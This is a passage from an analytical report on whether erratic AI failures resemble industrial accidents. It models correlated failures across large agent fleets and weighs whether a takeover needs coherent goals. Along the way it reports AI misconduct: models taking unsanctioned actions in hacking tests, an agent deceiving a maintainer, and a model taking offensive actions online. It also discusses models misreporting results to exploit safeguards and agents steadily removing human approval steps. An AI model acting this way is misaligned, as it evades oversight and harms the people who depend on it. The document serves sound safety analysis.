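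The fault developed over nine years. Until 2003, Knight used a program called Power Peg, which filled a customer's order through a series of smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was filled. Knight then stopped using the program but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the system and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new software to seven servers but missed an eighth, and nobody checked the work.

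When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

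Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made things worse, because those servers still had the old code and began to run it too.

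No automatic control halted the trading. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem, and it became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned, and the trades continued until Knight itself stopped sending orders.

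Perrow's theory explains much of this. Several apparently harmless changes, made years apart, interacted in a way nobody expected, and an attempt at repair spread the fault. But the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Deleting the unused code in 2003 would have removed the hazard, which is the kind of solution Leveson prefers.

The case also shows that accidents don't always come from variance. Power Peg made the same error whenever an order activated it. It would presumably have failed the same way again under the same conditions, so nearly all of its error would have been bias, even though it wasn't pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues expect failures dominated by variance to resemble industrial accidents, but an industrial accident can also come from a consistent fault that rare circumstances expose. AI systems could therefore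 have such accidents even if their errors became more consistent.

Accident-prone systems also aren't always obviously faulty. Power Peg had been broken for seven years before anyone activated it. Developers could easily miss a system that goes wrong only in unusual conditions, though Sohl-Dickstein may be right that they would notice one that behaves erratically all the time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

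The contents of a plant usually limit how much harm an accident there can do, because the plant can release only what it holds or produces. That limit can still be very high. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. But engineers and regulators know where a plant is and can estimate in advance what it might release, so they can inspect it, keep houses away from it and plan an evacuation.

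A general-purpose AI agent has no such natural limit. The harm it can do depends on the accounts, machines and people it can reach, and these may change with each new task. A company can restrict the agent's permissions but, as PocketOS found, the company may not know what the agent can already reach. The harm can also spread through connected systems. During Knight's 45 minutes, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so other investors traded at better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

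Dangerous deployments of AI are also harder to locate. Arnold and Toner contrast AI, which they expect to pervade society, with space shuttles and nuclear power plants, which are relatively few. The same model might draft letters at one site and operate pumps at another, and an inspector who examined only the model couldn't tell which it was doing. Copies of a model can also share a fault, so the same mistake may occur in more than one place.

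Agents are at less of a disadvantage in gathering accident statistics. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that an agent causes a serious failure in fewer than one task in a million. If tasks are independent, it needs about three million consecutive tasks without such a failure. A thousand agents that each complete a hundred tasks a day would reach that number in a month, much faster than power plants can accumulate experience.

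However, this evidence applies only to one system doing one mix of tasks. If the company updates the model or gives it a different job, the old record becomes less informative, by an uncertain amount. Records from traditional high-risk organisations often stay informative for longer because the organisations change more slowly. Dulac and colleagues wrote in 2011 that air traffic control had remained essentially the same for 30 years, and that aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75. Old AI systems may also stay in use after new versions are released. Arnold and Toner warn that companies could still be using models from 2020 decades later, just as some organisations still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

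Incoherent AI failures resemble industrial accidents most closely in that the system itself is not an adapting opponent. An erratic agent does not learn how to fool its inspectors, so engineers can fix one fault without expecting the agent to look for another way to do the same harm. But outsiders who know what confuses the agent can deliberately cause what would otherwise be an accident. Maas points out that people can hack AI systems or feed them deceptive data. In another of Arnold and Toner's invented cases, insurgents paint patterns on school buses that cause a military targeting system to identify the buses as enemy vehicles.

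### Who is responsible for an accident?

One objection to the comparison is that the word "accident" makes a failure sound like bad luck and hides the choices of those who deploy unsafe systems. An article from AIhub, a website about AI research, has a similar complaint about blaming "autonomous behavior". According to the article, if an agent deletes a company's live systems, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment, and attributing the deletion to the agent's autonomy hides those decisions.

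Nobody at Knight Capital wanted to lose $460 million, but the firm had chosen to run a fast trading system without adequate limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it had violated a rule on controlling the risks of market access. Less than a year before the $460 million loss, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and it had responded mostly by fixing that specific problem.

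Commercial pressure can encourage such choices. Arnold and Toner cite the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed under extreme time pressure to compete with an Airbus aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Organisations may also blame the wrong person after an accident. Maas warns that an employee who supposedly supervises an AI system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

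The objection is a good reason to investigate the people behind a deployment, but not to abandon the word "accident", because an accident can be unintended and still be someone's fault. Perrow's theory even implies a serious responsibility, since anyone who believes that a system will inevitably have accidents must decide whether to build it at all. Human choices also don't fully explain what an AI system does. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave seven models internet access during its hacking tests, only two took unsanctioned actions, so investigators who considered only the access would have missed an important difference between the models.

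## Can erratic actions across millions of instances cause a catastrophe?

An AI company can run far more copies of one model than an industrial firm can run plants. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. At that scale, an error so rare that hardly any single user would ever see it can still happen somewhere every few days. Whether such errors could cause a catastrophe or would remain separate accidents depends mostly on how many happen together and what the AI systems have access to.

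### One error in a billion actions

Suppose each action has the same small probability p of doing serious harm, and one failure makes no other failure more or less likely. The chance that all of N actions go well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one harmful action is:

- 1 − (1 − p)^N

In a hypothetical deployment, a million instances each take 100 consequential actions a day, and one action in a billion does irreversible harm. Together the instances take 100 million actions a day, so we should expect one harmful action every ten days on average, or about 36 a year. The chance of at least one is about 10% on any given day, 50% in a week and 95% in a month. Yet a single instance would run for about 27,000 years, on average, before doing irreversible harm, so a customer who used only one would have good reason to trust it.

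Thirty-six irreversible harms a year would be a serious problem, but not necessarily a catastrophe. If each harmful action destroys a million dollars' worth of data, the yearly loss will average about $36 million and usually stay within $12 million of that, so an insurer could price the risk. Independent errors almost never cluster. In this example, a day with ten harmful actions would occur about once every hundred trillion years.

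A larger fleet with independent errors therefore does more harm in total, but at a steady rate that people can plan for. This is reassuring only if the errors really are independent and no single error is a catastrophe in itself.

### Failures with a shared cause

If the harmful actions instead come in batches of 1,000, each caused by a single fault, and the average stays at 36 a year, a batch arrives about once every 27 years. The expected harm is the same, but responders get many quiet years and then a thousand emergencies in one day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a defect, an input or a supplier.

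A defect in a model's weights is present in every instance, but usually something has to trigger it in many of them at once, such as a false news report or a garbled message. Suppose a garbled message reaches all one million instances, and each has a one in a thousand chance of responding with a harmful action. About 1,000 of them will then do harm on the same day. Their failures would still be erratic, since they may all do different things and a rerun might produce a different thousand.

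*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI agents from an insurer's point of view, lists several triggers that could affect many agents in a short time, including poisoned training data, malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next, and flaws in a communication protocol that nearly all agents use. Most of these need an attacker, but an attacker who only wants to cause confusion doesn't need the agents to share a goal. The paper also treats dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds dependence on a small number of cloud companies. It also warns that agents with similar models and overlapping training data may converge on the same strategy without communicating. For example, many companies' content monitoring systems could all adopt the same mistaken view of what free speech protects.

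Even a weak connection between failures matters when the number of instances is large. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for groups of agents that vote on an answer, and it applies equally to agents that might do harm. If each of N agents fails with probability p, and the average correlation between the failures of two agents is ρ, then the share of agents that fail has this variance:

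- variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between agents' failures is 0, the variance of the fraction that fail shrinks towards 0 as the fleet grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, where p is each agent's probability of failing, however many agents there are. With a million agents and a daily failure probability of one in a thousand, we should expect 1,000 failures a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the number will hardly ever exceed 1,100. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 3,200, so many days would have few failures and some would have many thousands.

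Shared causes also weaken safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand uses. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million uses. But if 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance of a double failure is:

- 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

This is about 51 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower it only from 50.9 to 50.0 in a million.

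Errors that vary between runs are less likely to make many instances fail at once. Take again the two models that each do harm in 1% of runs, one whenever it faces a particular task and the other at random across all tasks. If every instance receives that task, all instances of the first model fail, but only about 1% of the second model's do. A whole fleet is therefore more likely to fail at once because of a consistent error, such as a false belief that all instances share. That would be an accident, like Knight Capital's, but not an incoherent failure. The finding that long runs have more incoherent errors is, if anything, mildly reassuring about simultaneous failure.

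### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models from different companies instead of one shared model seems to help less than one might hope, according to research on how often those models make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 language models to two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore used a measure that removes this effect:

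- similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models whose mistakes are unrelated score 0, and a positive score means that models make the same mistakes more often than chance would explain. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend, and the study didn't establish what does.

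In the same year, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in two public leaderboards. On one with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as machines, and this must explain part of the gap. More worrying for anyone who buys two models for safety, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

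Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model chose correctly 91–93% of the time on a standard test, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors by frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three of Google's Gemini models.

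Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which measures how much independent evidence n judges provide. The three frontier models count as about 1.4 judges. A panel of ten smaller judges, with a lower correlation of 0.21, counts as about 3.5. At that correlation, a panel of any size would count as fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges from seven model families provided as much evidence as two or two and a half independent ones.

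These figures describe the amount of evidence, not how often a majority vote will be right, but majority votes can also do worse than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

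Evidence from software is more encouraging. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received.

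Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. Diversity therefore helped, but shared errors removed most of its potential benefit. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs. Hossain and colleagues also got more independent evidence by mixing frontier models with weaker ones. The two kinds shared few errors, though the mixed panel's votes were slightly less accurate than those of the three frontier models alone.

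Most of these studies measured answers to questions with a known solution, so they don't show that models from different companies would take the same destructive action on the same day. The closest evidence comes from trading, where *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper doesn't establish whether the pattern holds outside financial markets. The studies do support the narrower conclusion that someone who uses one model to check another should not multiply the two models' failure rates as if the failures were independent.

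### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

One defect can spread widely through a shared supplier, as a non-AI case shows. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system, and it regularly sends customers small files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed machines around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the software to examine 21 values when the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had been there since February, but several earlier files had worked without trouble on customers' machines because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never needed to look there. CrowdStrike also had an automatic check for new files, but it approved this one because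 it relied on the same mistaken definition, which said that there would be 21 values. Two safeguards that share a cause of failure can fail together, and something similar could happen if one AI model approved the work of another that had the same false belief.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organizations.

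By 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99% of the affected software was running again. CrowdStrike also began to release such files in stages, so that a bad one would reach only some customers before anyone noticed. AI companies can release new models in the same way. Staged release works well when a fault appears immediately, as it did on 19 July. It works less well against a dormant fault, like the one that had gone unnoticed since February, because every stage can look fine until the wrong input arrives.

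*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that extra copies, detection and reversibility reduce only the risks specific to each agent, and that only structural prevention reduces the risk agents share. Its numbers are illustrative, and the CrowdStrike outage suggests that its claim about reversibility is too strong. Millions of machines failed together in that outage, but the harm was much less severe because the failure could be reversed.

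### Why random errors rarely build a disaster

Even if many AI agents failed at once, they might cause no more than a week of serious disruption. If a thousand confused agents each do something different, some will delete files, some will send wrong invoices and others will stop. Nothing makes their mistakes build on each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were effective because they divided up the work, which confused agents would not do.

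Organised harm usually needs many steps in the right order, and random actions are very unlikely to produce that sequence. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, and an erratic agent has a one in a hundred chance of taking each correct step. Its chance of completing all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. Even if each of the fleet's roughly 36 billion actions a year began a new attempt, an attempt would succeed about once in three billion years. An agent with a goal would not face these odds, because it would choose each step to lead to the next.

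People also respond to harms. If they could repair each of the 36 yearly harms in ten days, about one would be unrepaired at any time. If the harms were irreversible, 365 would accumulate over ten years, but the operators would have that long to notice and switch the agents off. An erratic agent won't resist being switched off or hide the evidence. PocketOS got its database back, and in the UK tests, an AI agent tried to deceive a maintainer, who rejected its code.

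This objection is convincing for most of what agents do. It is hard to see how agents acting erratically could design a new weapon or gain lasting control of a government.

### Hazards that people have already stored

In some places, however, people have already assembled the capacity for great harm. Examples include a missile on its launcher, a dangerous virus in a laboratory freezer and the power flowing through an electricity grid. Random actions would only have to release that capacity, which may take one or two wrong steps instead of ten.

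The program that Knight and Leveson chose for their experiment illustrates this. It reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile to intercept a threat, and its final output is a single value, true or false. Nobody connected the test programs to a weapon, but in a system built like this, one wrong value would be enough to launch a missile, and the harm would be the same whether or not the error served a goal.

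The reply to the objection has a weakness, because people guard dangerous things more carefully than they guard databases. They use locks, require two people to approve an action, and keep the most dangerous controls off outside networks. An erratic action would have to get past all these precautions at the right moment, so the independence of erratic actions matters again.

Returning to the invented fleet, suppose that one in a thousand of its 36 yearly harmful actions would release a stored hazard if nothing stopped it. That is one attempt about every 27 years. With two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand uses, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the failures have in common:

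| How the safeguards fail | Average time between releases |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 27 million years |
| 5% of failures have a shared cause | 540,000 years |
| Whatever confuses the agent also defeats both safeguards | 27 years |

The last row might describe a plant where the agent and both safeguards are instances of one model and all read the same false data. The plant's three layers of protection would then amount to one. Because the rates are guesses, we can't use the table to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. But it shows that the likelihood could change by a factor of a million without any change in how often the agents or the safeguards fail.

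### Access, speed and irreversibility

Erratic actions can therefore cause a catastrophe only if there is a stored hazard, the safeguards fail together with the agent, and three other conditions hold.

The first is access, meaning that the agent must be able to reach the trigger, either directly or through people who act on what it reports. A faulty warning system that controls no weapons could still lead to a war if officers believed it and had only minutes to decide. People control access more completely than the other conditions, because they can decide not to connect an agent to the trigger, provided they know what it can already reach.

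To cause a catastrophe, erratic actions must also do most of their damage before people can detect the failure and intervene. The PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds, and Knight Capital's trading system ran for 45 minutes before the firm stopped it. A disease outbreak is far slower, but it may spread widely before anyone knows it has begun. Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, makes it harder to detect a failure and intervene in time.

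Finally, the harm must be irreversible, or must keep growing after the original error. The harm from the Flash Crash of 2010 was largely reversible. According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, trading algorithms with similar rules erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, but only briefly. Deaths are irreversible. An epidemic or an exchange of missiles is worse still, because each infection or strike can lead to more without further action by the AI system.

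If all these conditions hold, erratic actions could kill a very large number of people. Extinction would be much harder to cause. A failed grid could kill many people in one region, but people elsewhere could send help and engineers could eventually restore power. A nuclear war or a pandemic could do far more damage, though whether either could kill everyone is disputed. An erratic AI system would not search for survivors or defeat their attempts to recover, so the hazard alone would have to be deadly enough to kill everyone, even in remote places. The stored-hazard argument is therefore stronger for large disasters than for extinction. The upper limit on the damage depends on what people build and store, so it could rise even if AI systems became no more capable or coherent.

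## Does a takeover require coherent goals?

To take over, AI systems would have to gain control over people or institutions, probably in many steps, and then keep it while people tried to get it back. A single wrong action would not be enough, though one involving a missile or a stored virus can do great harm. Sohl-Dickstein associated takeover with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and expected incoherent systems to cause accidents instead. His critics answered that a system could be incoherent by his standards and still take over.

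### What organised pursuit adds

Control helps with almost any goal, so the controller that sells the power plant's electricity has a reason to gather resources and resist correction. It might persuade the owner to let it run a second plant. If an engineer blocks one way of avoiding a shutdown, the controller can look for another. It can also combine steps that look harmless separately, such as ordering spare parts, requesting remote access and recommending fewer alarms. An erratic controller might do any of these things once, but it would have no consistent goal that led it to follow up.

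Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar danger in research. A model might slightly misrepresent its results in many tasks, until the company placed too much trust in a safeguard that the model later exploited. A careless model could misreport just as many results, but its errors would not tend to favour that safeguard, and the model would not be waiting to exploit it.

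In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a "country" of 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the main question is whether it would. A population of AI systems whose goals kept changing could not make the sustained choice that a takeover requires.

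### Long plans and uncorrected errors

Even rare slips can ruin a long plan, as in the earlier example of a 100-step job, unless the agent corrects them. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The agent makes a mistake in a share s of the steps and catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the plan, its chance of success is:

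- (1 − s(1 − c))^1,000

With a mistake in 1% of steps, the result depends heavily on how many the agent repairs:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Unrepaired mistakes per step | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% |

The agent in the last row is no better than the agent in the first row at getting a step right the first time, but it is about 21,000 times as likely to finish because it checks its work. So an agent can be somewhat erratic and still carry out a long plan if it corrects its mistakes. Checking helps less if the agent has a false belief that affects both the step and the check.

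Running many copies doesn't make up for a lack of correction. If a million instances each tried the plan independently and without correction, about 43 would succeed on average, but the first success would typically come after thousands of failures, which would give people many opportunities to notice and respond.

The need for secrecy also makes a takeover harder than an ordinary job of the same length, because an agent can repair a mistake but can't make a witness forget it. Suppose the agent repairs every mistake, but 5% of its mistakes alert someone who can stop it. Its chance of getting through all 1,000 steps unnoticed is about 61%. If half of them do, the chance falls below 1%. This favours Sohl-Dickstein's view, at least while people monitor the system and can stop it.

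However, this protection may not last long. Developers already train agents for long tasks, and Amodei expects AI systems' long-term coherence to increase as they become able to complete longer ones. The calculation also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole plan fail, but a capable planner might find another way to reach its goal.

### Humans are inconsistent too

Critics of the 2023 post pointed out that humans, its main example of incoherence, dominate other species. One critic imagined amoebas using the post's argument to conclude that they needn't worry about humans, because humans are inconsistent. People kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about it. An amoeba's behaviour fits a single goal better than a person's does, but that doesn't protect it. The same critic noted that the US Congress, however incoherent it may be, passes laws that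 bind people.

These examples are good evidence that a system doesn't have to be more single-minded than a human to be dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about takeover. People harm amoebas as a side effect, and can do so only because they are vastly more powerful and amoebas cannot organise a response. The people who build AI systems can study them, restrict them and switch them off. A confused system would need a very large advantage over these people to displace them through side effects alone.

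Human dominance also depends on organisation. People who often contradict themselves can build cities because they have written plans, contracts and colleagues who notice mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an organisation's rules may direct many people towards a more coherent goal than they could pursue alone. People also don't need to agree about much. Farmers with very different religions and politics have taken habitat from other animals because they all wanted land.

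Another critic proposed asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. On this view, a system with too much influence will kill people if it directs that influence at an outcome they can't choose. Humans are evidently good at bringing about outcomes despite their inconsistencies, since they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly ever appear by accident.

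Influence is better to measure than coherence because it concerns what a system can bring about, whether or not an observer can find one goal that explains its behaviour. Coherence still matters, though. Building a helicopter takes thousands of steps that fit together, so any system that can do it is coherent enough for that job. The remaining disagreement is about how much coherence a takeover would need, which nobody has measured.

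### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula defines effective capability as total capability times the fraction applied coherently, so a system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. He listed this as one way his conclusion might mislead. Suppose a system has a total capability of 100 and applies 60% of it coherently, giving it an effective capability of 60. A system with ten times the total capability but half the coherent fraction would have an effective capability of 1,000 × 0.3, or 300, which is five times as high. The coherent fraction would have to fall tenfold, from 60% to 6%, to cancel the tenfold rise in total capability.

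The same trend could continue for a long time without making systems less effective. If the coherent fraction halves with every tenfold rise in capability, a thousandfold rise divides the fraction by 8 and multiplies effective capability by 125. More generally, if the fraction is proportional to C^(−a), where C is total capability, then effective capability is proportional to C^(1 − a), which grows with C as long as a is less than 1. In this example, a is about 0.3.

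A less coherent agent can therefore overpower a more coherent one. An opponent with a total capability of 200 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 180, compared with 300 for the messier system. The capability not applied coherently also grows, from 40 in the earlier system to 700 in the messier one. The formula doesn't count this capability, but an agent with access to important systems could cause accidents with it. So the risks of takeover and accidents could both increase.

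The formula also makes it easy to count incoherence twice. When Sohl-Dickstein asked people to rank entities by intelligence, he told them not to consider how effectively each entity used its intelligence. His survey was about total capability, whereas arguments about takeover depend on effective capability. If a company finds that an agent completes 60% of its week-long tasks, that figure already reflects the tasks it failed through confusion, so reducing it again for incoherence would underestimate the agent.

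But the formula can also make a messy system look more capable of a takeover than it is, because it ignores when the system is coherent. One agent might pursue its goal in a random 30% of its steps, while another pursues it for three uninterrupted weeks out of every ten. Both have a coherent fraction of 0.3, but only the second has much chance of completing a long chain of dependent steps. Sohl-Dickstein recommended measuring effective capability by experiment, which would avoid both problems if the experiments included long tasks.

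He also thought that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. He wrote that people should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. If the human-dominance argument is right, this warning sign could come too late, because effective capability may rise steeply before coherence does.

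### Many systems with no common plan

People could also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Suppose a million agents set up software for companies, and once a day each agent either adds or removes a step that needs a person's approval. If they choose at random, the additions and removals nearly cancel out, leaving a typical daily difference of about 1,000 in either direction.

Now suppose the agents remove an approval 50.5% of the time, because their training rewarded finished tasks and approvals slow tasks down. They then remove a net 10,000 approvals a day on average, or 3.65 million a year, while random variation over a year is only about 19,000. No agent has a plan, and the pattern would be hard to see by watching a single agent.

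The earlier measure of error incoherence would barely register this. If a removal counts as 1, an addition counts as −1, and the right average is 0, then each agent's bias² is 0.0001 and its variance is 0.9999, so its error incoherence is 0.9999. Each agent acts almost purely at random, but together they reduce human control every day. So high error incoherence in each instance doesn't guarantee that a large fleet's errors will cancel out.

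For this to happen, the agents must be biased in the same direction, their small effects must add up, and people must fail to compensate. Amodei gives a reason to expect a shared bias even among different companies' systems: the industry shares many training methods, which may fail in a correlated way, and most systems may descend from a few base models. He raises this as an objection to the hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check.

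This kind of drift would differ from a takeover because the agents would not defend the result. If the companies noticed what had happened, they could restore the approvals, and no agent would hide the evidence or look for a way around them. The loss would last only if something else maintained it. For example, a company might fear that restoring the approvals would make it slower than its competitors, or people might no longer know how to do the work without the agents.

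For AI systems to take control themselves, something would have to keep the instances working toward the same outcome after individual runs ended. This could be a goal in their shared weights, notes and messages like those the Hugging Face agents used, or an organisation designed by people. Amodei expects copies of a powerful model to be able to work independently or collaborate as people do, and Sohl-Dickstein suggested that developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make individual models more powerful. Companies could therefore make the agents' actions coherent for commercial reasons, without wanting the agents to have goals of their own.

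### Coherence in developers' risk assessments

Amodei writes that the pessimistic argument for inevitable takeover rests on a hidden assumption that AI models pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal. He thinks models instead acquire many humanlike motivations and "personas" from the text they learn from. But he thinks some of their strange behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might decide that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else, or develop what would be a paranoid or violent personality in a human. He calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability "a recipe for existential danger".

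In Amodei's view, therefore, a dangerous system must behave coherently but doesn't need one fixed goal. A model that reached a bizarre conclusion by accident could still act on it competently for weeks.

Anthropic's formal assessments use coherence differently. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. The report on Opus 4.6, which NDTV dates to 11 February 2026, defines such goals as those that could motivate a model consistently across a wide range of ordinary uses. Anthropic writes that these goals are "not a strict prerequisite for all forms of sabotage". Its threat model also includes models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally and models that make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations.

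Anthropic concentrates on coherent goals mainly because a model that had them could systematically resist attempts to study it, which would make test results less reliable. It reasons that a model without such goals is very unlikely to do this, so the company can put more trust in its other tests. Anthropic says its case against misalignment that appears only in particular situations is weaker, because that case depends more on which situations it happened to test.

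Anthropic offers some evidence that coherent misalignment is hard to produce by accident. Its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, and one misbehaved inconsistently across settings, as if it had a general tendency to misbehave rather than a particular goal. They used heavy-handed methods to give another model a coherent hidden objective, and then needed intensive further training to stop it from readily confessing. This supports Sohl-Dickstein's view that coherence takes work, but most of the models in these studies were older and less capable than Opus 4.6.

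Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for the risk that it would reward a model for seeking power. No environment that Claude managed to score received more than 18. The check is useful but limited, because the scores came from one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also says it avoids training on extremely long tasks and tasks that affect the real world, which could plausibly teach a model to seek power. Developers who want agents to do such work will be under pressure to train them on it.

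Anthropic's reassurance about Opus 4.6 rests partly on the model's unreliability. Anthropic argues that the model's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans and to reason in ways that people can't read makes ambitious harm very difficult while it is monitored. This applies the argument about long plans to a real system. The argument will stop holding as models improve, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise.

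Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, gives coherence more weight. The company sees no reason to expect misalignment that appears only in some contexts to be coherent, strategic or covert, so it doesn't expect such misalignment to pose a risk of significant harm at current capability levels. The exception is when the situation that triggers a rare bad action also happens to be a good opportunity for serious damage, which Anthropic expects to be rare but possible. That expectation is reasonable for one model in a few settings, but at least one such coincidence becomes more likely across a very large number of uses.

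This assessment also excludes "honest mistakes", which the February report had included. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for earlier models, but that estimate doesn't cover disasters a model causes through confusion. Because the definition of the threat changed, the two reports' estimates don't cover the same risks.

Later incidents weakened the assumption that dangerous behaviour would be a sign of a broad hidden goal. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but "within a narrow scope", because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been set. In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged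 a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It thus treated determined pursuit of a narrow task as a reason for more concern, even though it had not found a model with a lasting plan to take control.

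The August risk report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on specific ones. Anthropic considers severe, undiscovered pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but it is only somewhat confident that it could prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It is more confident about containing context-dependent misalignment, partly because a model that caused harm this way would probably make several attempts, and monitoring would probably catch at least one. This assumes that the model can't reliably hide its attempts and that no single attempt does irreversible damage before anyone sees it.

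## Which kind of failure is easier to predict and detect?

A developer may be able to estimate how often an AI system will fail without foreseeing any particular failure. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many of its drivers will crash this year without knowing which ones or when.

Repeated testing can show roughly how often erratic failures occur. Suppose a plant controller neglects the reactor at random, on average one night in a thousand. Nobody could predict which night, but 10,000 simulated nights would contain about ten failures, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The estimate applies to the real plant only if the simulated nights resemble real ones.

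### The rule of three

Testers often see no failures at all. If they run n independent trials and the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. They can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
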